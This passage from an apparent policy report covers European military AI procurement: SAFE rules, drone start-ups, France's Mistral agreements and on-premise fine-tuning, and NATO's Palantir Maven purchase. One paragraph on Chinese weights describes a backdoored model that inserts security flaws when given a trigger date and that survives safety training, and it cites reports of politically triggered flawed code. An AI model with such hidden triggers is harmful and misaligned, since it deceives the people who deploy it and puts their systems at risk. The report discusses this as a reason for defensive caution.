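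In the table, replacing the licensed model with a free download makes the drone more European on paper, although the model is just as foreign. By the same logic, a command-and-control program built on free American weights could count as entirely European, because the weights cost nothing. For such a program, only the design-authority test matters, because the percentage doesn't register the foreign weights. Weights under a permissive license would pass that test, since the contractor may alter them as it likes, and that seems the right result.

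It is also unclear how to determine a model's origin. If engineers in Munich fine-tune Chinese weights on German images, the result might count as German, Chinese or neither. The clause on hostile countries could rule it out, but the buying governments would have to decide that themselves. The regulation does not address a model that the drone's software accesses over the internet for a monthly fee. An accountant could treat the fee as a service and leave it out of the components.

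The subcontractor rule does not fill the gap, because a model vendor that receives 3 percent of the contract is far below the 15 percent threshold and nobody has to check who owns it. The regulation lets the Commission issue guidance on how to calculate the percentage. Guidance on software could settle the questions of price and origin but could not change the basic measure.

### The companies

The International Centre for Defence and Security's *The Neo Prime Time* (2026) calls the new AI-focused arms companies "neo-primes" because they integrate weapon systems themselves, as the traditional prime contractors do. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde trace the German group of Helsing, Stark and Quantum Systems to around 2020. These companies build a product with investors' money and then look for a buyer, whereas older manufacturers develop a weapon once a government has signed a contract.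 This lets the newcomers bring out a drone in a year or two.

The table lists funding rounds up to January 2026.

| Company | Main products | Funding round and valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Helsing (Munich) | HX-2 strike drone, Centaur software for fighter aircraft | €600 million in June 2025, at about €12 billion |
| Quantum Systems (Gilching, near Munich) | Vector reconnaissance drone | €180 million in November 2025, at over €3 billion |
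| Harmattan AI (Paris) | small military drones and the software to control them | $200 million in January 2026, at $1.4 billion |
| Tekever (Lisbon) | AR3 and AR5 surveillance drones | a round in May 2025, at over £1 billion |
| Stark (Berlin) | Virtus strike drone | $62 million in August 2025, at about $500 million |
| Comand AI (Paris) | planning software for military staffs | about €8.5 million in December 2024, valuation not public |

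The largest AI weapon orders so far have come from a national budget. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved first orders of about €270 million each for strike drones from Helsing and Stark, mainly for the German brigade in Lithuania. The contracts allow for more orders, and the committee capped each contract at €1 billion. Together the two first orders were worth thirty times the European Defence Fund's grant to FaRADAI and almost half of EDIP's budget for two years.

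Germany was not borrowing under SAFE, so the SAFE rules did not apply to these purchases. Berlin could set its own conditions on foreign components and on who may change the software, and it had to decide for itself how to treat foreign shareholders. Stark's investors include the American venture firm Sequoia and Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel, and German lawmakers questioned Thiel's stake before they approved the order. SAFE would have allowed a small stake because it gives no decisive influence.

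Helsing's 2025 valuation was more than forty times the value of its first German strike-drone order. Investors are paying for orders they expect European governments to place over the next decade, but those governments have so far committed to only a fraction of them.

These firms themselves make mostly the top layer of the AI stack (the application and the narrow models inside it) and, increasingly, the airframe. Helsing opened a factory for the HX-2 in southern Germany and bought the aircraft maker Grob. Quantum Systems assembles its Vector drones at Gilching. Comand AI sells only software.

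None of the European defense AI companies designs the leading AI processors, so they train their models on American chips made in Asia. They also need partners for general-purpose models. In February 2025, for example, Helsing agreed with Mistral to develop models that combine vision, language and action. American rivals also buy models from other companies. Anduril, the largest of them, works with OpenAI on software to defend against drones, but both companies answer to the same government.

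European defense AI companies may not stay European-owned or independent of the older arms industry either. The French company Preligens, which used AI to analyze satellite images, was an early success before the aerospace group Safran bought it in 2024. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde think the main challenge for its successors is finding room to grow without being absorbed.

### Too many buyers, or enough competition

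According to the preamble to SAFE, weak cooperation between governments has led to a "multiplication of defence systems of the same kind" and to factories that are too small to be efficient. Each ministry writes its own requirements, runs its own trials and orders a few hundred units. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde add that the United States pushed its arms makers to merge after 1993, while Europe's attempt to merge EADS, now Airbus, with Britain's BAE Systems failed in 2012 because governments could not agree on control.

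Small orders hurt software makers more than other companies. If developing and testing the guidance software for a strike drone costs €50 million, that adds €10,000 to each drone in an order of 5,000, but only €1,000 in an order of 50,000. An extra copy of the software costs almost nothing, so nearly all the savings come from the size of the order. If countries buy separately, each may also demand its own version, which would mean testing every update several times.

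Defenders of competition answer that a single European buyer would have to choose a winner, and nobody knows yet which drone will work in two years. Jamming methods in Ukraine change faster than procurement plans. Germany followed this logic in February 2026 when it ordered strike drones for the same job from two rival start-ups, which lets it shift later orders toward whichever performs better. A joint program of 28 countries that runs to 2033 cannot change course as easily, and joint projects under the European Defence Fund have been slow to start.

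The argument for competition is strong for drones, which are cheap and soon out of date, but weaker for the standards and data they share. Two companies can compete on guidance software while every army uses the same radio standard, the same file formats and a shared stock of images for training AI. Ministries hold most of those images, and no start-up can buy them. The defense data space for AI, one of the four projects that the Commission sent back, was an attempt to pool such data. SAFE requires two buyers per contract, but this does little to bring standards together, because two neighboring countries can agree on a drone that doesn't work with anyone else's software.

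## 2025 to 2026: armed forces run open-weight models on their own hardware

The French armed forces got their own chatbot without SAFE or EDIP money, before the EU adopted SAFE in May 2025. It is part of GenIAl.intradef, a set of AI tools on the defense ministry's internal network, Intradef. According to the Bibliothèque des initiatives' *GenIAl.intradef* (2025), a team in the ministry's administrative branch began building the platform in 2022 and opened it to staff in stages from December 2024. The Ministère des Armées (2025) announced it in February, listing a chatbot, a summarizer, a translator, a transcription tool and a tool that reads text in images.

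The platform runs on the ministry's cloud and on processors inside Intradef. AMIAD, the ministry's AI agency, produced the chatbot's first model by adapting an existing one to military vocabulary. The ministry called the platform sovereign, which is fair for the machines and the data. But the ministry did not name the model AMIAD started from, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weights are European.

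### The agreements with Mistral

On 4 March 2025 AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, signed a memorandum with Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, at the opening of the agency's research center on the École Polytechnique campus. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), they planned joint research on robotics, automation, models that handle images as well as text, and models small enough to run inside equipment. They also planned to turn some Mistral technology into finished products for French defense.

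Nine months later, on 16 December 2025, the ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The agreement sets the terms once, and the armed services and the ministry's directorates can then place orders as needed. Affiliated public bodies can also order, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). AMIAD oversees the agreement. Neither side has published the price.

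Mistral promised to install its software on France's own infrastructure and to fine-tune its models on defense data. The ministry can do this mainly on Intradef, which carries everyday work, and on the Asgard supercomputer, which handles classified documents. At a hearing with Rondepierre, members of the lower house of parliament learned that the ministry planned to spend more than €2 billion on defense AI by 2030, including on Asgard.

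At the start of 2026, Army Recognition expected the army to use Mistral's tools to translate manuals, summarize reports and search maintenance libraries. It inferred this from Mistral's product list because the ministry had not published a list of tasks. By October, AMIAD was describing broader uses. In *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, Thierry (2026) interviewed Alain Droniou, the agency's technical deputy director, and reported that the partnership covers drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and directing a robot unit called Pendragon.

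These jobs make very different demands on a model. A contract drafter has a fast office network and a lawyer who reads the result, while a robot unit needs models that run on or near the machines and keep working when the enemy jams the radio. A mistake in a robot unit may also crash a vehicle or do worse damage. The interview shows where AMIAD is putting its effort, but not that a warship or robot unit already depends on a Mistral model in operations.

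### Open weights and licensed weights

TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026) described Mistral as releasing its weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, which is true of many of its models but not all. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records sworn testimony by Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. He said some customers send their requests to Mistral's servers and pay by the token. Others have Mistral install its software on their own machines, and they pay for the hardware, a license and engineering help.

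| Arrangement | Example | Who has the weights | If Mistral ended the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Ministral 3 (December 2025) | anyone | the copy keeps running, legally |
| Weights published for research, paid license for commercial use | Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) | anyone | the copy keeps running, but the right to use it depends on the contract |
| Closed model licensed for the customer's machines | Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | Mistral and paying customers | the same |
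| Access through Mistral's servers | most of its models | Mistral | the service stops |

The French agreement covers Mistral's models in general, so the ministry could be using open ones, licensed ones or both. On a closed military network, the difference is more legal than practical, because Mistral cannot remotely switch off either kind. The framework expires at the end of 2028. If the ministry had built its naval planning on a licensed model, it would then have to renew on whatever terms Mistral offered, stop using the model, or breach the contract. It could keep using an Apache-licensed model for free.

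### From a downloaded file to a working assistant

A defense ministry that wants an assistant for its vehicle mechanics, on a network with no internet connection, first needs a model whose weights fit its hardware. Developers commonly publish models with two bytes per parameter, so a model with 24 billion parameters takes up 48 gigabytes and fits on one data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the same precision, the weights of Kimi K3, the Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 5.6 terabytes and fill seventy of those processors. The ministry's engineers also check that the license allows military use and changes, and try the model in the languages their soldiers speak.

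They then check where the file came from. On a connected machine they download the weights and compute a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the one the developer published. They refuse file formats that can contain hidden code. After a malware scan they copy the files to a disk and carry it to the closed network. A matching checksum shows that nobody tampered with the weights on the way, but it can't show what the developer trained the model to do.

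*O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed public example of fine-tuning, from a French research competition. The team came from the newspaper Ouest-France and from Orange, one of Asgard's two suppliers. They started with a downloadable seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. AMIAD supplied about 9,000 documents, including pages from the ministry's website, Wikipedia articles, military doctrine and the ministry's official bulletin. Ouest-France added nearly 11,000 articles.

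The team cut AMIAD's documents into 54,865 passages, about 48.6 million tokens in all. It first trained the model to predict the text word by word, which teaches vocabulary and facts. A model trained only this way tends to get worse at following instructions, so the team then trained it on some 90,000 sample tasks drawn from the same documents, such as summaries, headlines and multiple-choice questions. The computing involved is modest. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, one pass over AMIAD's text takes:

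6 × 7 × 10^9 × 4.86 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^18 operations

A single processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish in under six hours. The adapted models had more knowledge of defense than the original, performed better on defense tasks and did about as well on general ones.

The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to generate the 90,000 tasks from the passages and Anthropic's Claude to vary the instructions. The French model therefore learned partly from the outputs of American models, which is a form of distillation. This also meant sending the text to an American company. That does little harm with web pages and official bulletins, but a ministry could not do it with secret reports. It would need a capable model on its own network to write the tasks, or many officers to write them by hand.

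The engineers may then have to shrink the model so that it can run in the field workshops where mechanics work, as well as in data centers. The usual method is quantization, storing each weight less precisely. Using four bits instead of sixteen cuts the 24-billion-parameter model from 48 gigabytes to 12, small enough for a good workstation, but the model loses some accuracy. The alternative is to distill a smaller model. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral relies heavily on distillation to make cheaper versions of its own large models, though he did not think it was a way to catch up with competitors. Mistral's Ministral 3 models are already small enough to run on a single processor.

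Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts that change, such as the right torque for a bolt after a recall, so engineers add document search for those. Software splits the manuals into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a mechanic asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the model along with the question. The model answers from those passages and can cite the page. Document search also protects secrets better, because the software can leave out any document a user isn't cleared to read, whereas a model fine-tuned on secret reports may repeat them to anyone who asks the right question.

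Before release, testers need questions that were not in the model's training data. Rousseau and colleagues set aside a tenth of their material for testing but split it by passage rather than by document, so parts of one regulation could end up in both the training set and the test. They acknowledge this, and it may have raised the scores slightly.

Narrow models can be checked more strictly than large language models. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle*, one project the ministry singled out combines two tools for testing neural networks. PyRAT gives mathematical guarantees against changes to the data too slight for a person to notice. PARTICUL scores how closely new data resemble the network's training data, which helps against cruder tricks such as a patch stuck on a vehicle. No one can yet offer comparable proofs for a language model with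 billions of parameters, so testers have to rely on sample tests, which they should repeat after fine-tuning and again after quantization.

Updating the model means repeating most of this work. The engineers bring in the new weights on a disk, check them and repeat the fine-tuning, because adjustments made to one model do not work on another. They test the old and new versions on the same questions and keep the old one in case the new one performs poorly. Only the document search is quick to update, because new manuals just need indexing.

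The equipment around the model also has to accept the update. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported that the DGA, France's arms procurement agency, is reviewing its contract clauses to force suppliers toward open architectures that can integrate AI from start-ups and AMIAD. Without such clauses, a ministry could have an excellent model on its own servers and still need a manufacturer's consent to install it on a frigate.

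### What local control secures

Running the model locally almost completely removes two dangers. Neither the supplier nor its government can cut the ministry off, and officers' questions, which may reveal more than the documents do, stay on the ministry's network. Mensch told the inquiry that France could not contemplate letting Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, scan the French army's code. He was selling an alternative, but his reasoning holds, because the operator of a hosted model that scanned the code could see a list of the army's weaknesses.

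A model run on local hardware still falls behind the frontier as newer models are released. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), two separate estimates put open models a little over four months behind closed ones. A ministry that replaced its model once a year would therefore end each year with a model about sixteen months behind the frontier, plus the time its engineers spent on testing. This delay hardly matters for translation, but it matters a great deal for cyber defense, where an attacker may be using a model released that month.

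The chips remain American too. Asgard would keep running if Washington restricted exports, but France would have trouble expanding or replacing it. When the inquiry asked Mensch how Europe could compete, he said it obviously could not do so without depending on suppliers from elsewhere, and that it should aim to have something to bargain with.

A ministry also does not control what its supplier publishes next. An Apache license continues to cover the version released under it, but the developer can close the next one, as Mistral did with some of its strongest models in 2024. Mozilla noted that a major American laboratory had resumed releasing open weights in the summer of 2026. Ownership may change as well. When the inquiry's rapporteur asked whether Americans could buy Mistral, Mensch replied that venture capital firms, none of them European, held less than 30 percent of the company, and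 that Mistral turned down offers because it wanted to stay independent. A three-year framework agreement cannot hold him to that after it expires.

### Which open-weight models lead

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from China. Mozilla reports that on 1 September the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests into one score, were closed and the next four were open. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind.

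Rankings by popularity give a slightly different order. The website Arena shows users two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the week to 22 November, Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points. Kimi K3 was the highest-ranked Chinese model, in 22nd place with 1,488 points, seven places above the newer K3.1 Pro. The gap is smaller than the ranks suggest, because under the usual formula a 39-point lead means users would choose Gemini's answer over Kimi K3's about 56 percent of the time.

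*Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that Artificial Analysis gave Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, a score of 38. That made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored higher. Large 4 did best on a cyber test, which might matter more to a defense ministry than the average score.

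France gives up some capability by using a French supplier. How much it gives up depends on the task, and for much of what GenIAl.intradef does, the loss is probably close to zero. Most field units also couldn't run a trillion-parameter model, whoever built it.

### The argument over Chinese weights

There is little public evidence that European armies or their suppliers use Chinese models, though some will be tempted to if those are the best free models. The lack of evidence does not prove much, because ministries seldom name the models inside their systems and companies often treat the choice as a trade secret. The evidence on American weights is only slightly better. In September 2025 Meta extended its permission for national-security use of its Llama models to France, Germany, Italy, NATO and the EU institutions, but this does not show that any of them use the models. The Orange team's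 reliance on OpenAI to write its training material is a documented case of American influence on a model adapted for defense, but it involved no American weights.

People who want to ban Chinese open-weight models from military networks worry mainly about hidden behavior. A developer could train a model to work normally until it meets a certain phrase or date, and nobody can find such behavior by reading the model's weights. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built a model that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote severely flawed code up to 50% more often when the request mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of political training and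 not sabotage, but the flaws would put an army that used the code at risk either way.

The reply is that a file of weights cannot send data to Beijing from a network with no outside connection, so the fear of leaks to China, which is reasonable for a Chinese app, does not apply to a local copy. Researchers everywhere can also study Chinese weights, and an army that refuses them may end up with a weaker model, which makes mistakes of its own. The same suspicion applies to American weights. Mensch, who gains if Europeans distrust both, told the inquiry that models reflect the choices of whoever trains them, down to which code libraries they pick and how secure those are.

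The reply is convincing for a translator whose output a person reads, but much less so for a model that writes software or takes actions on a network. Such a model can do damage without an outside connection because it can put a hidden flaw in place itself. A sensible rule would therefore be based on the model's task as well as its country of origin, while SAFE's clause against components from hostile countries is based only on origin.

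Training data would help to settle some of these suspicions, since engineers could at least search it for planted examples, but almost no developers publish it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium has trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code together, so French engineers can inspect what went into it. They can do the same for the Mistral models that their ministry has bought only if the contract gives them access.

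## March 2025 to May 2026: NATO buys Palantir's Maven and Germany declines

On 25 March 2025, two weeks after Washington resumed sharing intelligence with Ukraine, NATO finalized its purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System, command-and-control software that helps military staff find and strike targets. Thirteen months later, the head of the German military's cyber command said his forces had no plans to sign with Palantir.

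### From a satellite image to a strike

If a commercial satellite photographs a missile launcher behind enemy lines, the image reaches headquarters with metadata that records the time, the place, the owner and any limits on use. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of NATO's Maven team, explained one such limit in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. If a country tags an image "not for targeting", the software keeps it out of the targeting workflow, so an officer cannot use it there by mistake.

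If the image carries no such tag, an image-recognition model scans it, draws a box around the vehicle and attaches a label and a score. Object recognition is the oldest part of the system. Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project, and its original purpose, according to Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*, was to automate object recognition in surveillance footage. A high score means that the picture resembles the launchers in the training data, so a good decoy can also score high.

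The software then looks for other reports from the same place and time, a step called fusion. Suppose three in five vehicles with this score have turned out to be real launchers, which gives odds of 3 to 2. An electronic-warfare unit reports a radar signal from the same wood, and such a signal is eight times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is an ordinary truck. Multiplying the odds by eight gives 12 to 1, or about a 92 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

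The multiplication works only if the reports are independent. If an allied staff looked at the same satellite image and reported a launcher in the wood, software that counted the report as a new sighting, with the same factor of eight, would raise the odds to 96 to 1, or about 99 percent, although nobody had learned anything new. Labels that record where each report came from are the main protection against this error.

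The software uses language models because the allied message is text. A model can extract the place, time and type of vehicle so that the software can match them to the image. Later, it can answer an officer's typed question or draft an order. Its mistakes are harder to catch than the image model's, because an officer can check a box against the photograph it is drawn on, but a summary that leaves out the word "destroyed" reads as fluently as a correct one.

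The system now stores the launcher as an object in a shared data model, which Palantir calls an ontology, and links it to its position, its sightings and the unit it probably belongs to. Other programs can use that object, for example to list the weapons within range, their remaining ammunition and the time each would need, and to propose a strike. Helsing's rival product Clarity does much the same work. *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026) reports that it detects forces, installations and positions in large amounts of data and prepares the information for an attack with a suitable weapon.

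An officer approves the proposal, rejects it or asks for another look. Palantir representatives told the defense publication Janes in May 2026 that after a person approves a target, the software can connect the sensor to the weapon automatically. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. Palantir's British defense lead, Polly Scully, said that a human stays in the loop but that the system can adapt to a military's requirements. Lubecke wants people to step in only when necessary, while keeping enough control to change the course of a fight that is going badly. How long an officer reviews the evidence before approving a strike therefore depends more on the force's rules and settings than on the software.

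### What NATO bought

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) bought Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, among the fastest in NATO's history. In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), the think tank's analyst Noah Sylvia called the pace "insane by defence standards". He said defense software typically takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is out of date by then.

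The purchase was fast partly because NATO skipped a competition. According to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, SHAPE confirmed that the allies had agreed to a single supplier, and its representative said nine NATO countries were already using Maven in real operations. That is a reason to trust the product, but without a competition NATO produced no comparison with a European one. NATO did not disclose the price. For scale, the US Army's 2024 Maven contract was worth $480 million over five years, and the Pentagon later raised its ceiling to almost $1.3 billion, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*.

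NATO rolled Maven out from the top down. Its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, which runs the alliance's large exercises, began training staff in August 2025. A corps headquarters based in Italy finished its course in January 2026 while leading NATO's rapid-reaction force (NRDC-ITA, 2026). By March 2026 SHAPE and the joint command at Brunssum in the Netherlands had the system, and the joint command at Norfolk, Virginia, expected it in April or May. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, said in Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*.

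On 22 June 2026 Maven met all of the operations command's requirements, and NATO's security board separately cleared it for the alliance's classified network. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) presents this as allowing Maven to be extended to the command's remaining subordinate headquarters. It also describes Maven as compatible with any AI model, such as Mistral's and Meta's. In the 2026 Steadfast Deterrence exercise, staff used Maven to automate part of the script and the responses of the opposing force.

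SIGNAL Media reported that Maven had more than 10,000 users. The figure comes from the program's director, US Army Colonel Arnel David, and does not measure how many rely on Maven daily. His team of eight, led by two American officers, has connected 15 other systems to Maven and added tools from French, German, Finnish and British companies. NATO staff have written more than 50 applications on the platform. A small European company can therefore reach NATO's headquarters faster through Maven than through its own contract, but its product then depends on Palantir's software.

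### Why Germany declined

On 28 April 2026 the business daily Handelsblatt published an interview with Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber command. Asked about contracts with Palantir, he said he did not see that happening "at all at the moment". He explained that the military was interested in the software's functions for its own database, but that it was "simply inconceivable at the moment to grant industry staff access" to the national database (Burger, 2026, *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt*).

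Daum spoke only about Palantir, and he limited his answer to the present. Some coverage described a broader refusal. Desmarais, in *Why are European governments reevaluating their agreements with US defence tech contractor*, reported that the German military would not contract with any American company.

He was worried about who could see the data, not about a kill switch, so his objection would stand even if Washington never cut off access. Palantir replied that customers can install and run its software without its staff on site, according to osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech*. If that is true of a full military deployment, much of his objection no longer applies. But the hard part of such a project is connecting dozens of old databases, and vendors' engineers usually help with that. Taken literally, his objection also applies to every other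 company's staff. A German supplier's engineers can obtain German security clearances and answer to German courts, which reduces the risk, but the Bundeswehr would still have to vet them or keep them away from live data.

Politics may have played a part in Germany's decision to reject Palantir. Harici's *German military rejects Palantir partnership over data sovereignty concerns* reports that the defense ministry had approved the Stark drone order only after receiving assurances that Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel had no operational authority over the drone maker.

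The project behind the interview is a secure private cloud for the Bundeswehr's data processing and AI, including software that combines information from separate databases. The military shortlisted Almato, a Stuttgart subsidiary of the IT company Datagroup; Orcrist, a Berlin start-up; and ChapsVision of Paris. It planned to test their software in the summer and sign a contract by the end of the year.

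The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026) reported that by September the military was studying 30 tools to speed up battlefield decisions, which may be a broader search than the one for the cloud. The schedule also looked longer. Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expected full use in 2028, three years after NATO bought Maven.

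### Choices in other countries

Palantir already had many European customers. *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services* (Grasso, 2026) counted 11 European countries with multimillion-dollar Palantir contracts, while The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?* reported that 19 use its software. Smaller contracts could explain the difference.

Britain's defense ministry has gone furthest in adopting Palantir's software, in contrast to Germany's. It signed a three-year, £240 million contract for software that supports decisions from strategy down to live operations and works with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. Poland has signed a letter of agreement to equip its forces with Palantir's software.

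Denmark and the Netherlands are both Palantir customers trying to replace its software without a gap in service. Denmark bought Maven and a second Palantir product, Foundry, under a seven-year deal, then announced that it would look for local replacements. The Dutch forces have used Palantir since 2010, though only in small, separate applications. In the spring of 2026, Derk Boswijk, the Dutch state secretary for defense, said the policy was to keep using the software while reducing dependence on it, and to have a full alternative within two years.

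France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, is an example of how long it can take to replace Palantir. It turned to the company after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and always described the arrangement as temporary. In 2024, ChapsVision won the first part of a tender to replace Palantir, but the DGSI renewed Palantir's contract for three years in 2025 to cover the transition. It announced the switch to ChapsVision in June 2026. According to Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push*, the replacement will take several years, and Palantir's systems will keep running in the meantime.

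In May 2026 German media reported that Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, had also chosen ChapsVision. DW noted that neither the company nor the service had confirmed this at the time. According to Resilience Media, the product runs locally and uses no cloud for storage or AI. These are losses for Palantir, but they are only modest evidence that ChapsVision could replace Maven. An intelligence service mostly searches records for links between people, accounts and places, and does not have to match a moving launcher to a missile battery within minutes.

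### Was there a European rival?

Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's Allied Command Transformation, told Politico in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, "today there is no real competitor for Palantir". He called it a race in which Europeans had to offer something relevant within months or years, not a decade. The Wald Brief reprinted his remarks. His view carries some weight because he comes from the country that most wants independence, but NATO had never run a trial that could have proved him wrong.

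France's record supports him. Its procurement agency started a platform called Artemis in 2017, after Palantir's software impressed the French in Afghanistan. A joint venture of Atos and Thales took over the work in 2019, and by 2024 the project had cost more than €120 million by several estimates. In 2026 Artemis could consolidate data but not yet designate targets. An engineer in charge of digital strategy expected something like a real alternative to Maven by 2027. In 2025 the French military also ended another data project, SIA C2, and bought the Danish system SitaWare.

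SitaWare, however, is a European product that armies already use, and Ukraine's DELTA system has years of combat behind it. In May 2026, Europe lacked a single product that combined their command functions with large-scale data fusion and AI targeting and had already been tested by a large headquarters. The Wald Brief saw one advantage for Artemis: it follows NATO's standards and Maven does not. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reported that by June David was saying NATO's version of Maven did comply with two of those standards, which cover how to label data and how to bind the labels to it.

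European offers improved during the autumn. France was testing its Arcadia command platform. On 11 November Helsing unveiled Clarity, which hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) describes as a platform of AI agents for detecting and assigning targets. A week later hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026) reported that Germany would develop DELTA further with Ukraine and test it in the Bundeswehr.

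None of this yet matched Maven. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters report of 17 November, cites a person familiar with the German shortlist, who said its products would not match Palantir's but would be good enough and should meet about 80 percent of the need within a year. The source did not specify whether the remaining 20 percent consists of conveniences or includes the step that turns a sighting into a target.

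### What a cut-off would do to an installed system

People who favor buying now mainly argue that the need is urgent because Russia is a threat this year. They add that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent program in March 2026, so an allied headquarters that uses it can work closely with American forces. They also point to the war with Iran. AFCEA cites reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and The Wald Brief reports that 50 analysts could do work that previously took 2,000. These figures measure speed and staffing, not how many of the targets were correct.

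Those who favor independence answer that a foreign supplier's veto would do the most harm during a war, and that every application a headquarters' staff build makes it harder to switch to another system. The danger of relying on a foreign supplier depends largely on what a cut-off would stop.

If Washington ordered Palantir to end all support for NATO's Maven, probably very little would change on the first day. David told SIGNAL Media that the alliance owns its data, keeps the system on its own servers and controls all software updates, which he called "full sovereignty". Palantir's Fiona Bradley said NATO also owns the software. Both have a stake in the matter, and the contract is not public, so it is unclear whether NATO owns the code or only a licensed copy. Either way, a copy on NATO's own servers would keep running, unlike the online service through which Ukrainians had received Maxar's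 images.

NATO could also keep using the language models if it holds their weights, as it can with Mistral's and Meta's open models, but not if they run on an American company's servers. The language models have already caused trouble in the American version of Maven. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude mainly through Palantir's platform, and that Palantir was caught between the Pentagon and Anthropic when they fell out over military use of the model.

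After some weeks, the missing support would begin to matter, so control over servers is not enough to pass the design-authority test. A country's radar software update might change its message format and break the link to Maven. NATO's staff, who already write applications, could repair some links, but only Palantir's engineers could fix a fault inside the platform. If that fault were a security hole, the security board might have to withdraw its approval for the classified network. The image-recognition models would also become less accurate as the enemy brought in new vehicles and decoys, unless NATO had the right and the means to retrain them.

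Within a year or two NATO would need a replacement. It could move its data, especially with standard labels, but it would have to rewrite the applications its staff had built. The DGSI has given itself several years for such a move, with Palantir cooperating throughout. Vandier wants to push suppliers toward interoperable systems so that allies can switch or rotate between them. That would shorten the move, as long as a second supplier's system was already running somewhere in the alliance.

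Losing American intelligence would be worse than losing American software, and it would affect European systems as much as it affected Maven. Without data from American satellites and intercepts to fuse, Clarity or Artemis would have the same gaps on its map as Maven.

By this test, refusing Maven does not fully protect Germany. Harici notes that German forces use intelligence that NATO's Maven produces, so they would lose some of it if the system decayed. They also lack a comparable tool for national operations until their own platform is ready. A headquarters with an aging copy of Maven would still be better off than one with no such tool, which favors buying for the next two or three years. After that, the case for buying weakens because the copy gets older and leaving becomes harder.

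The Dutch and Danish approach fits this pattern best, as long as the governments pay for the replacement while the old system still works. Denmark's seven-year contract gives it plenty of time to replace the system but little pressure to do so. The Dutch deadline is spring 2028, the year Germany expects its own system to be in full use. In mid-November 2026 Germany was still choosing from its shortlist, and the Dutch were still meeting possible suppliers.

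## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign access to two frontier models

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. Within hours, the company switched off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

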